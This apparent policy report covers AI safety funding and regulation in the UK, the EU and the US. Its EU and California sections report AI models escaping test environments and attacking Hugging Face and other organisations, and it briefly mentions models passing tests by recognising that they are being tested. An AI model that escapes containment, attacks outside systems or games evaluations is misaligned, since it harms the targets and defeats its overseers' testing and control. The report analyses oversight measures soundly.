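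At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and with today's optimisers it is hard to predict which one will result. Silverstein and Ganguli will test an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works, developers might be able to steer training towards safer models. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. This is a clear example of possible capability spillover, because any developer could use a faster training method to build stronger models.

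A Canadian grant went to Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who studies failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A tester who tries 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet a company that handles a billion requests should expect about 1,000 failures. Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical methods that other fields use for rare events.

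It is too early to say whether the money has made AI safer. Projects last one year by default and two at most, so many of those that began in February 2026 will not finish before 2027. Each must end with a report on its findings and impact, and the institute's own team will judge whether the project delivered what it promised. Those judgements are useful for managing grants, but a project can meet all its targets without changing what any developer does. The evaluation would be more informative if outsiders assessed whether developers had adopted the methods and whether the methods worked on models that the researchers had not studied.

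The government said in February 2026 that the second round would open that summer, but by August the institute had closed applications and posted a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). It gave no reason, but expected to offer other academic grants. The £120 million announced in October could pay for another round, but the Treasury's announcement does not mention grants to outsiders. Stop-start funding is a poor way to build a field, because an economist or physicist who moves into AI safety on a one-year grant needs some prospect of a second one.

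### Are there enough good projects?

The first round is some evidence that the field has enough capable researchers with good ideas to use at least a modest increase in AI safety funding, though a shortage of such researchers is a common objection to spending much more. At the average grant of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, but the fund grew by £12 million and paid for 60. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution as a way to fund more projects that experts had already vetted. If that is right, a lack of money, rather than of good proposals, limited the first round.

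The evidence is limited, partly because nobody outside the coalition can compare the scores of the first 30 projects with those of the last 30, so the added projects may have been weaker. Some of the 800 applicants may also have relabelled work they were already doing. The institute turned down 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, either because the money ran out or because the proposals were not good enough.

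The pool of applications is far too small to absorb the largest budgets discussed in the previous section. At the average grant, funding all 101 shortlisted projects would cost about £45 million, and funding all 800 applications would cost about £360 million, or $480 million. The larger figure is around half of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI, and about 0.5% of the $100 billion that Jones calls easy to justify. A government that wanted to spend billions would have to train researchers and build laboratories first, or pay for things other than research, such as slower development.

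The response to a single call for proposals also understates how much funding the field could absorb. The call was open for only six weeks and offered most people a year of funding. Longer grants would probably attract researchers with secure jobs in other subjects. A smaller programme, the AI Safety Fund, has drawn plenty of interest too. AI developers and charitable donors set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million, and it chose its second group of projects from more than 100 competitive proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

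### Does the coalition solve the free-rider problem?

Canada's contribution is the easiest to trace. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, committed C$1 million (a little over £500,000). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects, all led by researchers at Canadian universities, that will each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of the researchers are fellows, confirms that the grants come through CIFAR's own programme.

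Canada is therefore paying its own researchers as part of an international project. Other countries can still use what the four projects publish, and funding domestic researchers makes the spending easier to defend at home. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented it as an investment in the country's economic resilience and its leadership in responsible AI. Canada's contribution is only about 2% of the fund, and the country may well get more out of the project than it puts in. LawZero is based in Montreal and is not among CIFAR's four projects, so other members of the coalition are presumably paying for its grant.

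Australia joined the Alignment Project in February 2026 through its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Neither the British government nor the institute said how much Australia was giving or whether the money would go to Australian researchers. Three months later, while still setting up its own AI safety institute, Australia signed an agreement with Britain to share information about AI risks and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

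American researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford received grants although no American government agency belongs to the coalition. American companies and foundations do contribute, so the country is not a pure free rider, but its taxpayers are getting research for nothing. This matters less than it seems for a best-shot good. If Silverstein and Ganguli find a way to make training predictable, Britain will benefit as much as if they worked there. A fund that accepted only British researchers would not have paid for other countries' scientists, but it would have had far fewer ideas to choose from.

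The foreign contributions look small beside what Britain spends without any coalition:

| Programme | Amount (£ million) | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, increase announced in October 2026 | 120 | British government |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | British government |
| Safeguarded AI, a research programme | 59 | ARIA, a British government agency |
| Alignment Project | 27 | The whole coalition |
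| Of which OpenAI | 5.6 | |
| Of which Canada | About 0.5 | |

The figure for Safeguarded AI comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. Transformer still called the £15 million fund a meaningful addition. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was also Transformer's main funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The field is small enough that a medium-sized country can become one of its main funders for less than the price of a new hospital.

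The coalition does not change the incentive to free ride, because members give what they like, no member made its contribution conditional on another's, and countries outside the coalition will be able to read the results. Britain lowers its partners' costs by advertising the call, checking the applicants and organising the expert reviews, so a country with a small budget can pick good projects without building its own grant agency. Britain's motives seem to be partly national. Ministers describe alignment research as a way to build public trust in AI and speed up its adoption, and they want Britain to lead the field. A country with such motives will pay for some research whatever others do, though probably much less than the world would want.

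Britain also cannot make companies in California or Hangzhou adopt the methods it funds. The British institute exchanges methods with national institutes in other countries, but they mostly have the same problem.

### Company money and independence

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of a fund for research on products like its own. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also support the fund and sell such products. These companies could influence the research without giving orders, because scientists who hope for another grant may avoid questions whose answers might embarrass the sponsors, and the fund's managers may prefer topics that suit sponsors they want to keep.

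Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, says something like this is already happening. In November 2026 he signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hendrycks then wrote that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the organisations meant to hold it accountable.

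The claim is plausible but hard to check. Hendrycks did not name the groups, and he is a critic of Anthropic who has advised xAI, a competitor. Some groups may have cited funding fears as a polite excuse for not signing a statement they found too harsh. Signing a public attack on a company is also different from publishing an unwelcome research result. Still, the worry fits the field's growing reliance on fortunes made in AI.

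If Hendrycks is right, the case for government funding is stronger, because a researcher with a state grant can annoy Anthropic without risking their funding. But a state fund that depends on company contributions loses part of this advantage.

The main reply to the objection is that the state runs the selection. OpenAI says that its grant neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. This is credible for the first round, because OpenAI joined after applications had closed and a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer its money. The AI Safety Fund also shows that company money can support research that is awkward for AI companies. It has paid for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and for studies of the agents' cybersecurity risks.

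The Alignment Project's rules protect it less well than this reply suggests. According to the AI Security Institute, each funder can score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to the grants it pays for. Amazon and Anthropic were members from the start, so they could have used these rights in the first round, and OpenAI could use them in any later one. No public evidence shows that a company has blocked or favoured a project, but an outsider could not tell, because the coalition has not published the scores or said which funder pays for which grant.

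Some of the expert advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. When the fund opened, Transformer noted that one of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. Another is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and a third, Bengio, founded LawZero, which received a grant. According to the AI Security Institute, the advisers guide the direction of the research and a separate panel assesses the applications. Expert advisers without such ties would be hard to find in so small a field, but the institute could disclose who is recused from which decisions.

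The institute probably depends on the companies more for access to unreleased models than for money. It could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million with less than a twentieth of its new £120 million, but it has no substitute for access, which the companies can withdraw at any time. The institute therefore has a reason to avoid offending them even if it accepts no more money from them, and only a law that made access compulsory would remove that reason.

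## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike Britain, the European Union (EU) has a law that obliges AI developers to let officials test their models. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, covers many uses of AI, from recruitment software to medical devices. One chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers, who must find and reduce the dangers of their models at their own expense. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't.

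### Which models count, and what their makers must do

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the abilities of the most powerful models will lead to large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the threshold in about a month.

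Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission's *Article 51* allows the Commission to apply the label to an equally capable model below the threshold, and to change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the label by showing that the model is not dangerous enough to warrant it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

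The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission. It then has four continuing duties under Article 55 of the Act, which RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces:

- Testing: evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Reducing risk: assess and limit the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model.
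- Reporting: tell the authorities about serious incidents without undue delay.
- Security: protect the model and the computers that run it from theft and intrusion.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act doesn't require a licence, so a developer that has done its tests can release a model without waiting for approval.

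### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes down what level of risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that level. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each new model's risks and safeguards. It must usually also pay outside experts to test the model, unless a similar model has already proved safe or no qualified testers are available. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and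 five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, about 25 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

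A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law, and *Article 55* requires it to show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. Signing mainly gives a company a known way to demonstrate that it is meeting its duties, but doesn't prove that it is. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited.

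### Powers and first cases

The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. When these powers began, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could therefore owe up to €600 million. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

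The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission tests a model, it can ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have, including access to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces). It can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't watch the test. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Before it can impose a fine, it must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

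Two incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 were the first test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

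The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

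By early December the Commission had not fined anyone or restricted any model. According to unnamed sources in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. Officially, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

A case against the two companies might fail because both attacks happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they go on sale, and several lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from "the development" of a model, so a developer that sells powerful models in Europe must also manage the dangers of building them. Stanciuc's sources similarly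 suggested that the attacks could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Both readings are plausible, and the choice between them probably matters more than the size of any fine. A company may run a new model internally for months before selling it. If the exemption covers that whole period, the law will not apply when the model is newest and its developers understand it least.

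### What the 2026 amendments changed

European companies had campaigned for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment. They got a delay only for high-risk uses:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
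| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other powers over those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left the compute threshold unchanged. They made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI products that a company or corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, and for supervising AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. They also removed the Commission's power to turn a code of practice into binding rules for everyone, so the code will remain voluntary.

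### Who pays for safety

The Act funds safety work without a tax or a grant programme by requiring each developer to pay for its own tests, safeguards and outside evaluators. This makes developers bear some of the costs that their models might otherwise impose on other people. It also avoids some of the free-rider problem in public funding, because the EU doesn't need other governments to contribute.

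The Act could increase AI companies' safety spending by an amount that is large compared with public budgets. A 5% increase from the estimated 2025 level would be $20 million to $35 million a year. But nobody has measured how much the Act has added. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had written safety policies before the code existed, and would have done much of this work anyway.

A company that spends money to satisfy a regulator will spend it on work the regulator can check, such as a test report, rather than on a five-year study of why models deceive people. The Act also requires "state-of-the-art" testing. This gives developers a reason to invent cheaper tests, but discourages them from inventing stricter and more expensive ones, which they may soon have to use on all their models. If nobody invents better tests, every developer can comply with poor ones.

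Much of what companies learn also stays private, and a finding that only one developer and the AI Office can read is not a public good. Article 55 protects the trade secrets that companies give the Commission, which is reasonable because publishing a model's weaknesses would help attackers.

Regulation and public research can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. If one of the Alignment Project's grants produces a reliable way to estimate rare failures, and experts accept it as state of the art, the AI Office could argue that every developer selling in Europe has to use it or an equally good method.

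The EU itself spends little on AI safety research. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, funds safety alongside much larger efforts to make European AI more competitive, so the total spent on safety is hard to work out. One of the clearer examples is ELSA, a network of laboratories working on safe and secure AI, which received about €7.5 million for three years from 2022.

The enforcement operation is also small. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. If each person costs €150,000 a year, which is a guess, 40 staff would cost €6 million a year. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing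 for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which it appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

This is too few people to check everything the largest AI companies claim. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, with supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Digital Omnibus tells the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but names no amount. The AI Act also doesn't charge general-purpose model developers a supervisory fee like the one large platforms pay under the EU's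 Digital Services Act.

### Why a company in California obeys

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Because the Act applies where a model is sold, a developer can't avoid it by training its models in Texas unless it also gives up its European customers. Leakage is usually a danger when a law applies to the place of production, as when a factory moves abroad to avoid limits on pollution.

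The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of companies to follow European rules worldwide. The effect is strongest when Europe is a valuable market and making a separate version for it would be expensive. AI models partly fit this description. If a company tests a model for biological dangers before releasing it in Europe, the results also apply to the same model elsewhere. Safeguards are easier to vary by region, because a company can block a feature or add a filter in one region only.

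Most developers have a strong financial reason to stay in the European market. If a company sells €4 billion a year in Europe, spending an extra €50 million on tests and safeguards would take 1.25% of those sales, too little to justify leaving. A company is more likely to withhold a model if it sells little in Europe, if it can't tell what the law requires, or if compliance would force it to change the product everywhere. It might also withhold a model to put pressure on legislators.

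Developers have so far complied in some cases and delayed or withheld products from the EU in others. Most leading Western developers signed the code, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's questions. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day in August 2025, five days after the new duties began. But in 2023 Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in the United States, and in 2024 Meta withheld models that could interpret images and Apple delayed several AI features.

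Those delays show that companies will keep AI products out of Europe, but they are weak evidence against the AI Act. All three came before its duties for general-purpose models took effect. Google and Meta were mainly in dispute with privacy regulators, and Apple blamed competition law. The evidence that companies comply with the Act is also limited, because they released models for a year before the Commission could fine them.

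Companies that sell nothing in Europe can also harm Europeans. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack a hospital in Lyon even if its developer has no customers in France. The EU has little leverage over such a developer, and even less if a foreign government protects it. The EU's large market therefore only partly solves the weakest-link problem. According to Uuk, the EU is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

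### The industry's case on cost and delay

Opponents of the Act often quote an estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which helped produce the cost figures behind that estimate, objected that the costs would fall only on high-risk systems and mainly on companies without quality controls of their own. Both analyses date from 2021, before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so the estimate is of very little use for judging the Act's cost to frontier developers.

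For those developers, delay could easily cost more than testing. If the company with €4 billion of European sales had to launch there three months late, it could lose up to €1 billion of revenue, 20 times the €50 million it spends on tests and safeguards. This helps explain why companies complain so much about unclear rules, and their complaints have some merit. The EU's own Digital Omnibus says that late standards made the Act more burdensome than expected, although that remark concerns high-risk systems. Companies also face different rules elsewhere, including American state laws. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe firms that don't know which rules and standards to follow. They argue that more consistent rules would make trade easier and give companies less opportunity to shop around for a lenient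 regulator.

Fixed costs are also harder on smaller companies. A €20 million compliance bill is 0.1% of annual sales for a company with €20 billion in sales and 4% for one with €500 million. The compute threshold exempts most start-ups, but not a European company trying to catch up with the leaders. Mistral signed the code of practice in the same month that its chief executive signed the letter asking for a pause.

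The case for a pause is weaker for the largest developers. They can afford the tests, most have promised to do them anyway, and the Act lets them release a model as soon as they finish. If a test reveals a serious danger, the resulting delay is a benefit of the law. The costs would be harder to defend if developers spent the money on paperwork that made no model safer. The AI Office may struggle to distinguish such paperwork from useful testing because its safety unit has only about 40 people.

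## The United States: state laws, federal bills and voluntary agreements

Most of the developers that the EU is trying to regulate have their headquarters in the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and informal pressure, while members of Congress have drafted several bills. American decisions matter to other countries because foreign regulators can mainly threaten a developer's sales, while American officials also have jurisdiction over its laboratories and computers.

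### Three state laws

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier developers in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required them to test their most powerful models, submit to annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first American law on frontier AI safety. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed.

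| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework | A safety framework |
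| Reports and audits | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger; no yearly audit | Serious incidents within 72 hours; no yearly audit | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 requires each company to write and publish its own safety framework and update it every year. According to Brookings, a think tank in Washington, the framework must cover independent assessments, protection of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents, among other things. Before releasing a model, the company must also publish a summary of the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessment results. The state attorney general can fine a company that breaks its promises, but the law doesn't set a level of safety that every model must reach. A cautious company that promises more in its framework therefore takes a greater legal risk.

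According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, companies must report a model's behaviour if it causes death, serious injury or loss of control, or creates a material risk of any of these. California gives them 15 days to report, which is a long time when an AI agent can break into another company's systems in minutes. New York's 72-hour limit is more useful, and is shorter than the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach.

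SB 53 covers some dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, which the EU's AI Act might not. Large developers must summarize the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send the summaries to the state. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. Companies may be more candid when their reports are confidential, but, as under the AI Act, other developers learn nothing from them.

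The fines are small. California's reach $1 million per violation, and New York's reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Under the AI Act, the same company could owe up to $600 million. The state laws therefore depend less on fines than on bad publicity and the chance that a broken promise will count against a company in a lawsuit.

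Enforcement may soon face a test. Transformer's July 2026 briefing *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that the latest model from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have violated SB 53. SpaceXAI is also challenging a California law in court. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* warns that the case could undo AI transparency laws in general if judges accept the company's arguments.

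Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that check AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 does give developers an incentive to be audited, because a court may take an audit into account if someone later sues the company.

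SB 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster on which university researchers could run experiments they can't afford today. Under the law, a state agency is to design a framework for the cluster by 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the official entry for the framework, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed no filing. SB 53 provides no money to build the cluster. At a rough price of $30,000 each, 1,000 advanced chips would cost $30 million before buildings and electricity, almost as much as Britain's whole Alignment Project.

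### What California proposed in November 2026

After AI models attacked outside companies during tests in the summer of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up stronger rules. The order revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published the resulting proposals on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The main proposals appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

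- Standards: the state would set baseline safety rules for all AI developers, who now write their own.
- Outside checks: independent testers would examine powerful models during training, development and deployment.
- Shutdown: companies would need a verified way to stop their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Limits on recursive self-improvement: the state could cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

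The outside checks would include independent monitors inside the laboratories, according to Hashim and colleagues. A monitor on site can see a model misbehave months before the public hears of it, and can compare what a company publishes with what its staff know. The arrangement also risks capture, because a monitor who spends years among the same engineers may come to share their view of what is acceptable. The state would do well to rotate monitors and pay them itself.

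An emergency shutdown order would put far more pressure on a company than the existing fines. A company with $20 billion in annual sales would lose about $55 million each day its products were offline. Losses that large are also a reason to give companies a quick appeal, since officials will sometimes be wrong. The order would work on models a company runs on its own computers, but it couldn't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. California might also struggle to enforce it against a developer that trains and runs its models in Texas.

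Most of these proposals would need the legislature's approval to take effect. Newsom wanted action within 30 days, according to *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026). California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with legislators on the proposals from January. But a California law normally takes effect in the January after it passes, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028. A bill can take effect sooner if two thirds of legislators vote for it as an urgent measure. Moses also mentions the state budget and emergency powers as faster routes.

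### Federal orders and agreements

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Hashim objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that private companies still had the final say over which models to release. The federal government became more involved in June 2026, when President Trump issued an executive order on AI. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, two of the most capable American models were also unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government. In July OpenAI obtained government clearance before releasing GPT-5.6.

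These events show that the White House can stop or delay a model without waiting for Congress to pass a safety law. This lets the government act quickly, but it makes planning hard for companies because no act of Congress defines what a model must do to win approval. How the White House uses this power also depends on who is president and how well a company gets on with the administration. Hashim and colleagues call the executive branch capricious and think it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent a catastrophe.

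In August the administration followed the order with a voluntary framework for developers, but did not publish it. Companies have little to lose by breaking commitments the public has not seen, though it may be sensible to keep the details of tests for weapons or hacking skills secret.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the next agreement, a public accord, at the White House. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, let an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a committee of their boards to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

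Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies have a reason to expose a rival that cheats, but less reason to expose a weakness they share, such as a test that every model can pass by recognising that it is being tested. Some of the promised measures were already in place. The accord is still worth having for the audits, if the auditors can see what they need and publish what they find.

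In December the administration set a deadline for one part of the accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be.

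### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with duties and penalties. The main bills of 2026 differ in who checks the models and in what happens to state laws:

| Bill | What it would do | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Require twice-yearly audits of frontier developers and disclosure of catastrophic risks | No state laws aimed at developing AI models for three years |
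| FRONTIER Act (revised, November) | Use independent organisations to check models; let the government block dangerous ones | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Put government testers inside companies; set binding standards; let the government block models that fail | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Require government approval before release, with testing by independent organisations | Stronger state laws remain |

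Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

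Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so independent organisations would have a lot of influence over what counts as safe. If developers choose and pay these organisations, the most lenient one may get the most business. The regulator could prevent this by assigning an organisation to each company, or by withdrawing approval from organisations that miss obvious faults.

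Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strictest of the bills. Government testers would examine a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. Liability is useful because it also covers dangers the testers failed to think of. But damages beyond what would bankrupt the company add little deterrence, so a country also needs rules that apply before the harm.

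It is also the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. A federal agency could require a company to state a limit on how fast its models' capabilities, or development resources such as compute, may grow, and then hold the company to that limit. The agency could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

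One of the sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, which gives the SAFE AI Act a better chance than a bill with only Democratic support. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Democratic sponsor Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, the full set of measures would be in force in the autumn of 2028. That seems too slow for a law about AI systems that may soon help to design their successors.

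These proposals include little research funding. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act covers safety frameworks, incident reports and penalties, but no research grants. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR bills without mentioning a research fund in any of them. The White House accord obliges companies to pay for controls and audits of their own models, and the main California proposals also concern oversight. These measures would raise spending on safety inside companies but would pay for little of the published research that every developer can use.

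### One national rule or many state rules

Pre-emption is the power of federal law to displace state law, which exists because the US constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can expressly ban certain state laws, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also set a national minimum that states may exceed. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

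Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws in other ways. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a national law that would override state laws that conflict with federal policy. The draft was to leave in place state laws on child safety and several other subjects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*.

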